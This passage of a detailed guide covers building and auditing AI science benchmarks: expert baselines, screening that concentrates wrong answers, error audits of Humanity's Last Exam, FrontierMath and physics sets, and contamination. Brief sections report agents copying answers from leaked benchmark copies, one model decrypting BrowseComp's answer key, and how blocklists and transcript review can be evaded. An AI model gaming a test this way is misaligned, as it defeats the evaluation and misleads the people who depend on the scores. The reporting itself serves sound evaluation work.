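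CritPt took the most time per question, with each full problem needing more than 40 hours of expert effort. At GPQA's rate of $100 an hour, that would be over $4,000 a problem and more than $280,000 for all 71. Zhu and colleagues describe nine months of close work between AI researchers and physicists, though they give seven months elsewhere in the paper.

Those hours included several kinds of checking. Coordinators and authors went through each draft together and read models' attempts at it, looking for ambiguities and loopholes. Other physicists then checked the algebra, and a science writer edited the final text. The team also tried not to tailor problems to one model's weaknesses, because that would have made comparisons between models unfair.

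The main risk of such a long project is that models improve before it is finished. GPT-5 came out near the end of CritPt's data collection. It still failed most of the problems, but a sponsor can't count on that. Burnham recommends releasing a few questions early, from the harder end of the planned range, to see how well models do. If models solve these easily, the sponsor can change direction before paying for the rest.

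### Measuring how well people do

A human baseline is the score people get on the benchmark's questions. Without one, readers can compare models with each other but not with the specialists whose work the benchmark is meant to represent.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the models. It proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a test of general ability, but on GPQA even skilled outsiders with web access scored close to chance. A frontier science benchmark needs specialists to test against, in fields that match the questions.

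*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who report a human baseline to state how many people took part and how their test differed from the model's. It asks developers without a baseline to explain why and give another reference point. *BetterBench* (2024) scores benchmarks on their human baselines, awarding 10 of 15 points for a human score and the other five for explaining how the makers obtained it.

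That explanation would have prevented much of the confusion over GPQA Diamond, where at least four figures for expert performance are in circulation:

| Figure | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's expert validators | All questions collected |
| 74% | The same experts, with admitted mistakes counted as agreement | All questions collected |
| Just under 70% | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |
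| 81.3% | GPQA's expert validators | Diamond |

The first two figures don't describe Diamond, though people often attribute them to it. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, for example, gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on the 198 Diamond questions.

The 81.3% expert accuracy figure on the index site LabIndex refers to Diamond, but it is probably too high. The makers used the experts' answers to choose the questions, so the same answers can't fairly measure how hard those questions are. Under the acceptance rule, at least one of the two experts had to answer each Diamond question correctly, so their average could not fall below 50%.

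A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, each expert has a 65% chance of answering correctly, and experts admit to a quarter of their mistakes. Both experts are right on 42% of the questions. On another 11%, one is right and the other admits a mistake. The makers keep only these questions, just over half of the total. The experts' accuracy on them is 89% rather than 65%, purely because of this selection. Diamond's questions were not equally hard, so the example can't give the true figure, but it shows why a baseline should come from people whose answers weren't used to select the questions.

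OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that the company had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that its o1 model beat them. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. This is the best of the four figures for comparison with a model, because the experts had played no part in choosing the questions. But OpenAI's announcement omits how many experts took part, how long they had, and whether they stayed within their own fields. With only 198 questions and one answer to each, chance alone would give a margin of error of about six points either way.

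*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a blog post, notes that the widely quoted 69.7% figure isn't in the original GPQA paper. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, credit that paper with a 70% expert baseline, probably rounding their own company's result.

The same post argues that a model that scores above 69.7% is not necessarily superhuman, because a biologist would struggle with the physics questions. It estimates that scientists score about 55% outside their own field, assuming that every expert answered questions from all three subjects and got everything in their own subject right. GPQA's experts scored only 65% within their own fields, so the second assumption is doubtful and the estimate is little more than a guess.

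The broader objection is sound, though. On GPQA Diamond, o1 averaged 77.3% overall, but 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry. Determining whether it also beat chemists at chemistry would require an expert baseline for each subject.

The comparison also depends on whether the baseline is one expert or several. Three experts who each score 70%, and whose mistakes are independent, would reach about 78% by majority vote, roughly level with o1. Real experts tend to get the same faulty questions wrong, so a panel would gain less. Wang and colleagues suggest a consensus baseline for FrontierScience, using people from each speciality. They haven't measured one, and it would be expensive because each research task takes three to five hours. At four hours per task, three specialists each completing all 60 published tasks would need 720 hours in total, which would cost $72,000 at GPQA's rate.

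### Signs of a weak process

Buyers who lack the expertise to judge the questions can look at how the makers checked them, most usefully by comparing the time a reviewer spent with the time a specialist would need to solve the problem. Fifteen minutes may be enough to review a multiple-choice question that took half an hour to write. But if a task should take a specialist three hours and the reviewer spent ten minutes, the reviewer can have done no more than read the author's solution.

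Reliance on a single reviewer is another warning sign, because one person may miss an error or reject a sound question out of ignorance. In a review of biology, chemistry and health questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers found a disagreement rate of 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, and 18% when several reviewers took part. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that the others had missed. The organisers were defending their own benchmark against criticism, so they had a reason to prefer the lower figure, but such cases are a fair argument for having more than one reviewer and letting the author reply.

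A buyer should also ask what the question writers were paid for. FutureHouse, a non-profit that applies AI to biology, investigated the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. In a passage quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, it blames the errors it found on the benchmark's incentive for contributors. They could submit only questions that the models got wrong, and a wrong reference answer makes a question more likely to qualify. A safer contract makes part of the fee depend on a second specialist independently reaching the same answer.

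The supplier should be able to say how many questions it collected, how many it rejected or revised, and how often the specialists agreed before discussing their answers. Only about a third of the questions written by GPQA's well-paid experts reached its Diamond subset, so a supplier's accepting nearly every question is a reason for doubt, although its authors may have been exceptional. Without a record of the original disagreements, the buyer can't tell whether the reviewers checked carefully and found few problems or barely checked the questions.

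## Screening out easy questions and finding wrong answers

Many sponsors use model screening, which means they try each new question on current AI models before paying a specialist to check it, and keep only the questions the models get wrong. Screening is cheap and ensures that the benchmark starts out hard. However, questions with wrong reference answers pass the screen much more easily than questions with right ones, because a model that solves the question correctly is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong.

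### How screening concentrates errors

Suppose a sponsor receives 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers, and keeps only the questions that models fail. Models fail 95% of those 50, since they can match a wrong answer only by luck or by making the author's mistake. They also fail 10% of the 950 sound questions. The sponsor therefore keeps about 48 questions with wrong answers and 95 sound ones. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% of the submissions to about a third of the benchmark.

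In general, let e be the share of submissions with wrong answers, w the share of those that models fail, and s the share of sound questions that models fail. The share of wrong questions in the finished benchmark is then ew / (ew + (1 − e)s). Better models hardly change w, but they reduce s. Authors who take exactly the same care will therefore produce a worse benchmark as models improve:

| Share of sound questions that models fail | Sound questions kept | Wrong questions kept | Share of benchmark that is wrong |
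|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% |
| 10% | 95 | 48 | 33% |
| 2% | 19 | 48 | 71% |

In the last row, the sponsor gets only 19 sound questions from 1,000 submissions, mixed in with 48 wrong ones. At GPQA's price of $200 per question collected, each sound question costs more than $10,000.

Models failed about 13,000 of the 70,000 questions attempted for Humanity's Last Exam, or 19%, and those questions went on to human reviewers. If 5% of all the attempts had wrong answers and the models failed 95% of those, screening raised the share with wrong answers from 5% to about 26%. The reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

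Screening for questions that models fail also selects for faults other than wrong answers. A model will usually fail a question that leaves out a necessary assumption, and a grader that can't recognise a correct answer in a different form will mark the model wrong on a sound question.

A specialist's check after screening can greatly reduce the share of wrong questions. Suppose the specialist catches 80% of the wrong questions and mistakenly rejects 10% of the sound ones. In the middle row of the table, about 10 wrong and 86 sound questions would remain, cutting the share of wrong ones from 33% to 10%. In the last row, the share falls only from 71% to 36%, and the sponsor would need a second check. The specialist could get the same result by checking all 1,000 submissions before screening, but with seven times as much work in the middle case. Screening first makes sense, provided the reviewers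 know that a third of the questions they check may be wrong.

### Estimating the ceiling

No check catches every wrong reference answer, so the sponsor also needs to estimate the ceiling, which is the score a model would get if it answered every question correctly. The usual method is to measure how often independent experts reach the reference answer. For all the questions collected for GPQA, this suggests a ceiling of 65%, or 74% if cases where the experts admitted a mistake count as agreement.

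The true figure could be higher or lower. Experts make mistakes that they never notice, and the estimate wrongly counts these as faults in the questions. They also sometimes choose the answer that the author wrongly marked as correct, which makes a faulty question look sound.

GPQA Diamond should have a higher ceiling because its makers filtered the questions by expert agreement. Rein estimates that the ceiling is between 74% and 100%.

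A rough calculation narrows that range. It assumes that 74% of the collected questions are sound, and that an expert who meets a faulty one picks its reference answer a quarter of the time, as if guessing among four options. To score 65% overall, the experts must then get 79% of the sound questions right. Sound questions on which both experts agree with the author make up 46% of the collection, and faulty ones make up less than 2%, so about 97% of the questions on which they agree are sound. If experts pick the reference answer to a faulty question half the time, that share drops to 85%. These figures leave out the questions that entered Diamond after one expert admitted a mistake, but they support Rein's guess that the true ceiling is in the upper part of the range.

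A model can score above the estimated ceiling, perhaps partly by luck. If 26% of a set of four-option questions are faulty, a model that solves all the sound ones and guesses on the rest would score about 80%. The estimate may also be too low, or the model may have seen the answers. Rein points out that authors' mistakes can also be predictable, because many people share the same misconceptions and a reader can often tell which answer the author intended despite a typo. A higher score above the ceiling may therefore mean that a model has become better at predicting question writers' mistakes. An auditor can test for this by counting how often the model gives a reference answer that specialists have rejected.

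### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam expected some errors to remain. About a month after the announcement, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* offered a bounty to anyone who found a major error in a cleaned-up version of the questions.

FutureHouse then used human reviewers and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology answers against published research. According to The Decoder, it found that about 29% were wrong or misleading. It released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

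The organisers' own estimates are lower. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the reference answers in the whole public set. They also set up HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

For biology, chemistry and health, their single-reviewer figure of 25% is close to FutureHouse's 29%, so much of the dispute is about how many people have to reject an answer before it counts as wrong. Requiring several reviewers lowered the figure to 18%, but it can miss a wrong answer that only one of them knows enough to reject.

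For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 public questions. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models attempted it eight times. Internal experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions without changes. When a question looked repairable, two separate teams of experts proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689, or 28%, are still uncertain because the experts disagreed or the team lacked the necessary knowledge.

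One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can give slightly different results for the two roles. But the question was about the algorithm, for which the rate is in theory exactly 1, so a model that gave the correct answer was marked wrong.

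Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so the total can't be used as an error count. The published scores allow a better estimate. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points on the full text-only set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the set. Four other models' scores give the same figure.

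The screening effect is also visible in the scores. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed questions after correction, while its overall score implies only about 24% on the rest. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 52% and about 40%. A sound question got into the benchmark only if it was hard enough for models to fail, but a fairly easy question could get in if its listed answer was wrong. Models can solve such questions once the answer is corrected.

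Other explanations are less flattering. The uncertain questions are still in the set and may lower the scores on the rest. Models also suggested some of the repairs, so the new answers may be closer to the answers models tend to produce. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to human experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The corrections raised the scores of all seven models with published results by 8 to 12 points on the full set and left their order unchanged. One would expect this if nearly every model loses the point on a wrong question. Wrong questions make real differences between models look smaller, but they don't necessarily change the models' order.

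Models' confidence can help auditors find such questions. Zhai and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answers and compared its confidence with its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between the two, fell from 63 to 28 after correction. The model had often been confident in correct answers that were marked wrong. An auditor with a small budget could therefore start with the questions that several models fail with high confidence.

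### FrontierMath's estimate rises from 7% to 42%

Makers can also badly underestimate the errors in their own benchmark. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* says the original release estimated that 7% of problems were faulty, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong answers and faults in the answer-checking scripts. It also estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. If the error rate was 7%, most of the other 30% would have looked like mathematics that was still too hard for those models.

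By 2026, AI models were good enough to help check the problems. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that people would check each flag. On 12 June, it released a second version with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. Together, these make up 42% of the benchmark, six times the first estimate of about 7%.

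The errors were about as common in the hardest problems as in the rest. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest group (38%).

The revision changes the meaning of earlier scores. If models could not earn the point on any of the 128 faulty problems, the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 was about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% there, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It may therefore have solved most of the problems that had a correct answer on file, although readers would have taken its score to mean that half of the benchmark was still beyond it. The highest possible score was probably somewhat above 57%, because some errors don't prevent a model from earning the point. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores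 rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

### Benchmark errors, grader errors and model errors

A model can lose a point it deserves even when the reference answer is correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of apparent failure. In a benchmark error, the question or its reference answer is faulty. In a grader error, the question and reference answer are sound, but the grader fails to recognise that the model's correct answer matches the reference. In a model error, the model gives a wrong answer to a sound question.

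The group, mostly physicists at Yale University, published its audit of six physics benchmarks in September 2026. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams or contain problems of similar difficulty. Specialists wrote the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

On four of the benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. They reviewed all 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and the 56 on CritPt for which they could find a suitable expert. Grader errors on these two are unknown because the auditors had no record of how the original graders judged each question.

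| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers. One PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of (√6/18)P, but the grader gave it zero. On UGPhysics, which supplements its rules with a judge model, only 3 of the 22 failures were grader errors.

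The benchmark errors range from slips to missing information. In one HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars, the author had the right formula but made an arithmetic mistake and recorded −√2 instead of 2 − √2. CritPt's challenge 44 asks for the lowest energy of a model of interacting quantum spins but doesn't define the spin variables. Physicists commonly use two definitions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. CritPt's reviewers missed this ambiguity in several rounds of review, perhaps because people who always use the same definition don't notice when it is missing.

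When the model was actually wrong, it had often failed to read the question closely. One HLE-Physics problem asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. In a CMT-Benchmark question, it overlooked a limiting case that the question explicitly allowed, in which electrons can't move between sites and the material can't be a superconductor. In another problem, it applied a valid argument about the centre of mass to fragments that land at different times.

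### Testing the corrected physics scores

Ansari and colleagues conclude that frontier models are close to saturating these benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose on all the expert-written ones: from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt.

A score can rise because the model earns more points or because the auditors remove questions it failed. Multiplying each score by the number of questions separates the two:

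| Benchmark | Questions before → after | Score before → after | Average number correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 96 → 91 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 75 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 27 → 79 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 31 → 43 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 23 → 47 |

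On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model earned far more points under a better grader. Answers like the rope tension are easy to verify, so these increases are convincing. The increases on the expert-written benchmarks need a closer look.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose after the audit only because the auditors removed 86 questions. The model gave slightly fewer correct answers than before the audit. With the same number as before, it would have scored about 82% instead of 78.7%.

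That is reasonable if the 86 questions really were faulty, so the result depends on the reviewers' judgment. The reviewers were physics doctoral students who saw the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. Two of them reviewed 84 of the 98 failed questions and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 11 of those 24 cases, one reviewer found a benchmark error and the other found a grader error, so neither attributed the failure to the model. In the other 13, one reviewer attributed it to the model.

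If the auditors wrongly removed 13 questions that the model really had failed, its corrected score would be about 71%. If a quarter of the 86 removals were mistaken, it would be about 66%. Both figures are well above 47.3%, so the audit's main conclusion holds, but 78.7% is more precise than the evidence supports. The AI-written preliminary review is a bigger concern, because it could have led both reviewers to make the same mistake.

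The choice of questions to audit also favored GPT-5.6 Sol over its rivals. The auditors reviewed only questions that it had failed in every attempt (up to five, the last one with tools). A faulty question stayed in the set if GPT-5.6 Sol passed it, even if another model failed it. GPT-5.6 Sol led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.25 points before the audit and by 3 points afterwards. The selection alone could have produced a gap of that size, so a buyer shouldn't use the corrected scores to choose between these two models.

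The CMT-Benchmark audit provides the strongest result for an expert-written set. The auditors reviewed every question, repaired 29, removed only one, and used the same grader before and after the repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by about 12 points after the repairs. The auditors also asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which makes it harder for a plausible argument to mislead them. A repair could still make a question easier by accident, and each question had only one reviewer.

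**CritPt.** The auditors had no access to the official answers, so they worked out their own. Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% on all 70 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% under the auditors' procedure on the 56 challenges they reviewed, before any repairs. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two raised this to 87.5%. About 50 points of the 55-point gap between the reported and final scores came from something other than these changes.

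The choice of 56 challenges can explain only a small part of that. Even if every correct answer in the official results had been among those 56, the score on them would have been about 40%. The other 42 points must come from differences in how the auditors ran and graded the test. They let the model use tools through OpenAI's Codex software, graded with a judge model instead of CritPt's scripts, and compared the responses with their own answers.

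How to interpret the scores depends on which of these differences was responsible. If the official scripts reject correct answers, or many official answers are wrong, the public leaderboard score leaves out most of what the model can do. If the auditors' answers are wrong, the corrected score is too high. Each problem had a single reviewer, who could use AI tools but had to verify the result. A reviewer who relied too much on a model could have reached the same wrong answer as the model being tested.

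A separate result from Anthropic gives the auditors some support. Ansari and colleagues report that the company obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. The model, the corrections and the judge were all different from the auditors', but both efforts produced scores in the high 80s, which makes it more likely that the official scoring is mainly at fault. However, Anthropic has an interest in a high score for its own model, and the two groups of experts may have made similar choices. CritPt's makers could test this most directly by comparing their private answers with the auditors', question by question.

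Near-perfect scores on sound questions would not mean that models can do physics research unaided. Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents had not fully solved any.

### Running an audit

An auditor should sample questions that models passed as well as ones they failed. Suppose models fail 300 of a benchmark's 500 questions and pass 200. The auditor reviews 60 of the failed questions and finds 24 faulty (40%), then reviews 40 of the passed ones and finds 2 faulty (5%). These rates suggest that about 120 of the failed questions and 10 of the passed ones are faulty, or 26% of the benchmark, which puts the score ceiling at about 74%. An auditor who looked only at failures might have applied the 40% rate to the whole set. The passed questions can also reveal contamination, since a model that gives the same wrong answer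 as the benchmark may have seen it before.

The failures should come from several developers' models, so that the questions the auditor removes don't depend on a single model's weaknesses. With a sample of 100 failed questions and an error rate of about 30%, the margin of sampling error is roughly 9 points either way. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish a slightly flawed benchmark from a badly flawed one, but not to compare two models that are a few points apart.

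Two specialists should solve each sampled question before they see the reference answer, the model's response or any AI-written commentary. To save money, the auditor can use models to search the rest of the benchmark for suspicious questions.

Each type of error needs a different remedy. After a grader error, the benchmark's maker can grade the saved responses again. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, and that five models gained a point without being rerun. A faulty question takes more work, because the models have to answer the corrected version. Epoch AI found a faulty question at the same time and reran the corrected version with every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only two of them solved it. After a model error, the question should stay as it is, even if every model fails it.

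The published results should include the original score on all questions, the original score on the questions that remain, and the new score on those questions. Readers can then see how much of a change comes from removing questions and how much from repairing others or improving the grading. For HLE-Physics, the second score could have been as high as 82%, and readers would have known that the removals explained the increase.

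Every revision also needs a version number and a list of changes, and the old version should remain available. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, but people still quote the scores without their version numbers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. That is 37 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's earlier 50%, but part of the gain comes from corrected questions, and readers can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

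## Keeping the questions out of training data and web searches

A benchmark with sound questions and correct answers can still mislead if a model has seen them before. Training data may contain exact copies of the questions, reworded versions, or web pages that discuss the answers. A model with a search tool may also find an answer during the test. Developers can also train a model on similar questions, which isn't contamination but can raise a score just as much. Each of these leaves different evidence, so a check that rules out one may miss the others.

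### Exact copies in training data

The oldest check looks for text that the benchmark and the training data share. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that this check flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks. Leaving out the flagged examples barely changed most scores. The researchers concluded that either the check had flagged far too much or contamination had little effect. In the translation tests, for instance, most flagged examples matched news snippets in one language, without the translation the model had to produce.

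That result may not hold for stronger models. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that, on all but one benchmark, larger Llama models gained more than smaller ones from the same share of contaminated examples.

An outsider usually can't search a developer's training data, but can test whether a model recites the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran this test on four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set, or about 155 of its 448 questions. The models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi reproduced none.

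If a model reproduces the question, options and answer word for word, that is strong evidence that it trained on them. Failing to reproduce them is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model may remember an answer without reciting it in response to the prompt used.

The same paper recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This penalty is probably too harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, which is the model's accuracy on the questions it did not recite:

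| Benchmark | Questions recited | Reported score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the remaining questions. It may have memorised those too, or it may have been able to solve most of them anyway. Either could explain the scores, so ERNIE's fall to last place doesn't prove that it is the weakest of the four. *LeakScale* (2026) makes the general point that finding an overlap establishes a risk, but measuring its effect requires knowing how the model would have scored without the exposure.

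### Reworded questions and discussions of the answers

A developer can train a model on benchmark questions by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the training data for the model Soofi S contained reworded GPQA questions, including some from Diamond, in English and in machine-translated German. GPQA has no training portion, and Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, gives its only portion the default label "train". Outsiders spotted the questions soon after release because the team had published its training data, and the team withdrew its GPQA scores. A developer that keeps its training data private could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

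A search for shared text would probably miss reworded questions. Evaluators can instead reword the public questions and see whether scores drop. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports an average drop of 7 points on MMLU, but almost 20 in law and in ethics.

Rewording can also make a question harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when its questions were reworded. They therefore subtracted an uncontaminated model's drop from the drop of each model they tested. After this correction, Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded one. The method failed when the models had trained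 on the reworded questions instead, because those were then the familiar ones.

Freshly written questions avoid this problem. GSM1k (2024) is a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, and Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, cite it as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families. In Xiao and Cheng's analysis, new questions made it possible to identify models that had trained on reworded ones, because those models scored 33 points higher on the wording they had seen in training. It is difficult to write new questions that are exactly as hard as the originals. This is feasible for school arithmetic, but writing a counterpart to each CritPt problem would take a physicist another 40 hours.

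Anthropic tried this approach in 2026 when it tested its model Claude Mythos Preview. One of the tests was CharXiv, which measures how well models read charts from scientific papers. Most of the CharXiv questions and answers that Anthropic searched for were in its training data. The company then altered 100 questions so that the answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so the exposure had probably added little to their scores. Anthropic left another test, MMMU-Pro, out of its results because most of its questions were too hard to alter without changing their difficulty.

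Web pages that give away an answer without repeating the question are the hardest to find. One way to estimate their effect is to test a model under conditions where it should fail. BrowseComp questions are meant to require extensive web searches, but Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of them correctly with no search tool and no separate reasoning step. In some of its longer responses, it worked out the answer from general knowledge. Among the short responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on how much the model had memorised. The same check would not work for GPQA, because a model that knows enough science should answer those questions without searching.

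### Finding the answer during the test

Han and colleagues at Scale AI examined the search logs of three agents from the AI search company Perplexity. The agents found copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face while answering about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer but gave the one from the copy instead.

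When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. These questions made up only 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the leak added about half a point to the total score. That could change which of two models with close scores ranks first, but it is tiny compared with the gain from having a search tool.

The check looked only for Hugging Face addresses, so it missed papers, blogs and forums. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were also lower when the agents could see only pages from before its release, which suggests that later pages had helped the agents. GPQA scores hardly changed under any restriction, even with no web access.

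Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, went further and examined the content of the pages. They distinguished between search results whose address suggests a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. They used a judge model to find the last kind. On one medical test, it caught 83% of the cases that human reviewers had identified, with no false positives.

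They report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no suspicious web address came up (20.8%). But the judge found that the agent had seen the answer to only three of the 149. Copying those three answers would add at most two points, so much of the difference probably has another cause, such as the 77 questions being harder.

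Google's Gemini Deep Research showed an even larger gap between how often it found answers online and how much its score improved. It opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, because it could already answer nearly all of them. A leak could raise a weaker model's score on a harder test by more.

### How Anthropic guarded Humanity's Last Exam

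The Humanity's Last Exam team tried to remove questions that a web search could answer. According to Scale AI, the team used search-equipped models to find candidates for removal, checked each one by hand, and replaced some of those it removed. This could not stop people from posting answers later.

Anthropic therefore added two safeguards when it tested Mythos Preview with web search. First, a blocklist stopped the model from opening any address that matched a known pattern. It covered entire sites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI's pages and homework services such as Course Hero. It also covered individual papers, blog articles, social media posts and a discussion thread about the exam. Second, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed every transcript and flagged any attempt that seemed to have taken an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong.

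A blocklist takes little effort and stops the model from opening a listed page, but someone must already know about the page to list it. If a user uploads a new copy of the questions to an unlisted site, the model can still open it. The transcript review can catch that if the reviewer recognises the page as a copy. A forum post that solves the same problem without mentioning the exam is harder to spot because it may look like ordinary research.

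Both safeguards can also lower a score unfairly. Blocking all of Hugging Face hides legitimate scientific material, and a model marked down for copying an answer might have worked it out without help. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts it marked down, so readers can't tell how often the blocklist failed.

With these precautions, Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without. The blocklist and the review make it more likely that the extra 8 points came from research and calculation rather than from finding the answers online. They don't address whether the model saw the questions in training, which could have raised its score without tools.

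### Marker strings, encryption, private sets and new questions

Benchmark makers can put a unique marker string in every file that contains their questions. Developers can then search for the string and delete those files from their training data. A model that can reproduce the string must have been trained on text containing it. But this method relies on developers to do the filtering, and the filter misses questions that someone has copied into a forum post or reworded without the string.

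Encrypting the answers keeps them out of search results and ordinary training data, but it protects less well against an agent that can browse and run code. Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answers while taking the test.

A private set withholds the questions as well. Humanity's Last Exam has one, which Scale Labs describes as a defence against contamination and "benchmark hacking". A private set also helps detect leaks, because a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, and a small private set leaves a wide margin of error. However, an evaluator testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers has to send the private questions there and trust the developer not to keep them.

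Private benchmarks have not saturated more slowly than public ones, which suggests that leaks are not the main reason scores rise.

Replacing the questions regularly is the strongest defence against training on them, since a model can't have trained on a question written after its data was collected. But each question of Diamond quality costs about $600, so replacing all 198 would cost nearly $120,000 every time. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so to compare scores across versions, the maker has to keep some old questions, which are the ones most likely to have leaked.

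### Who could see FrontierMath

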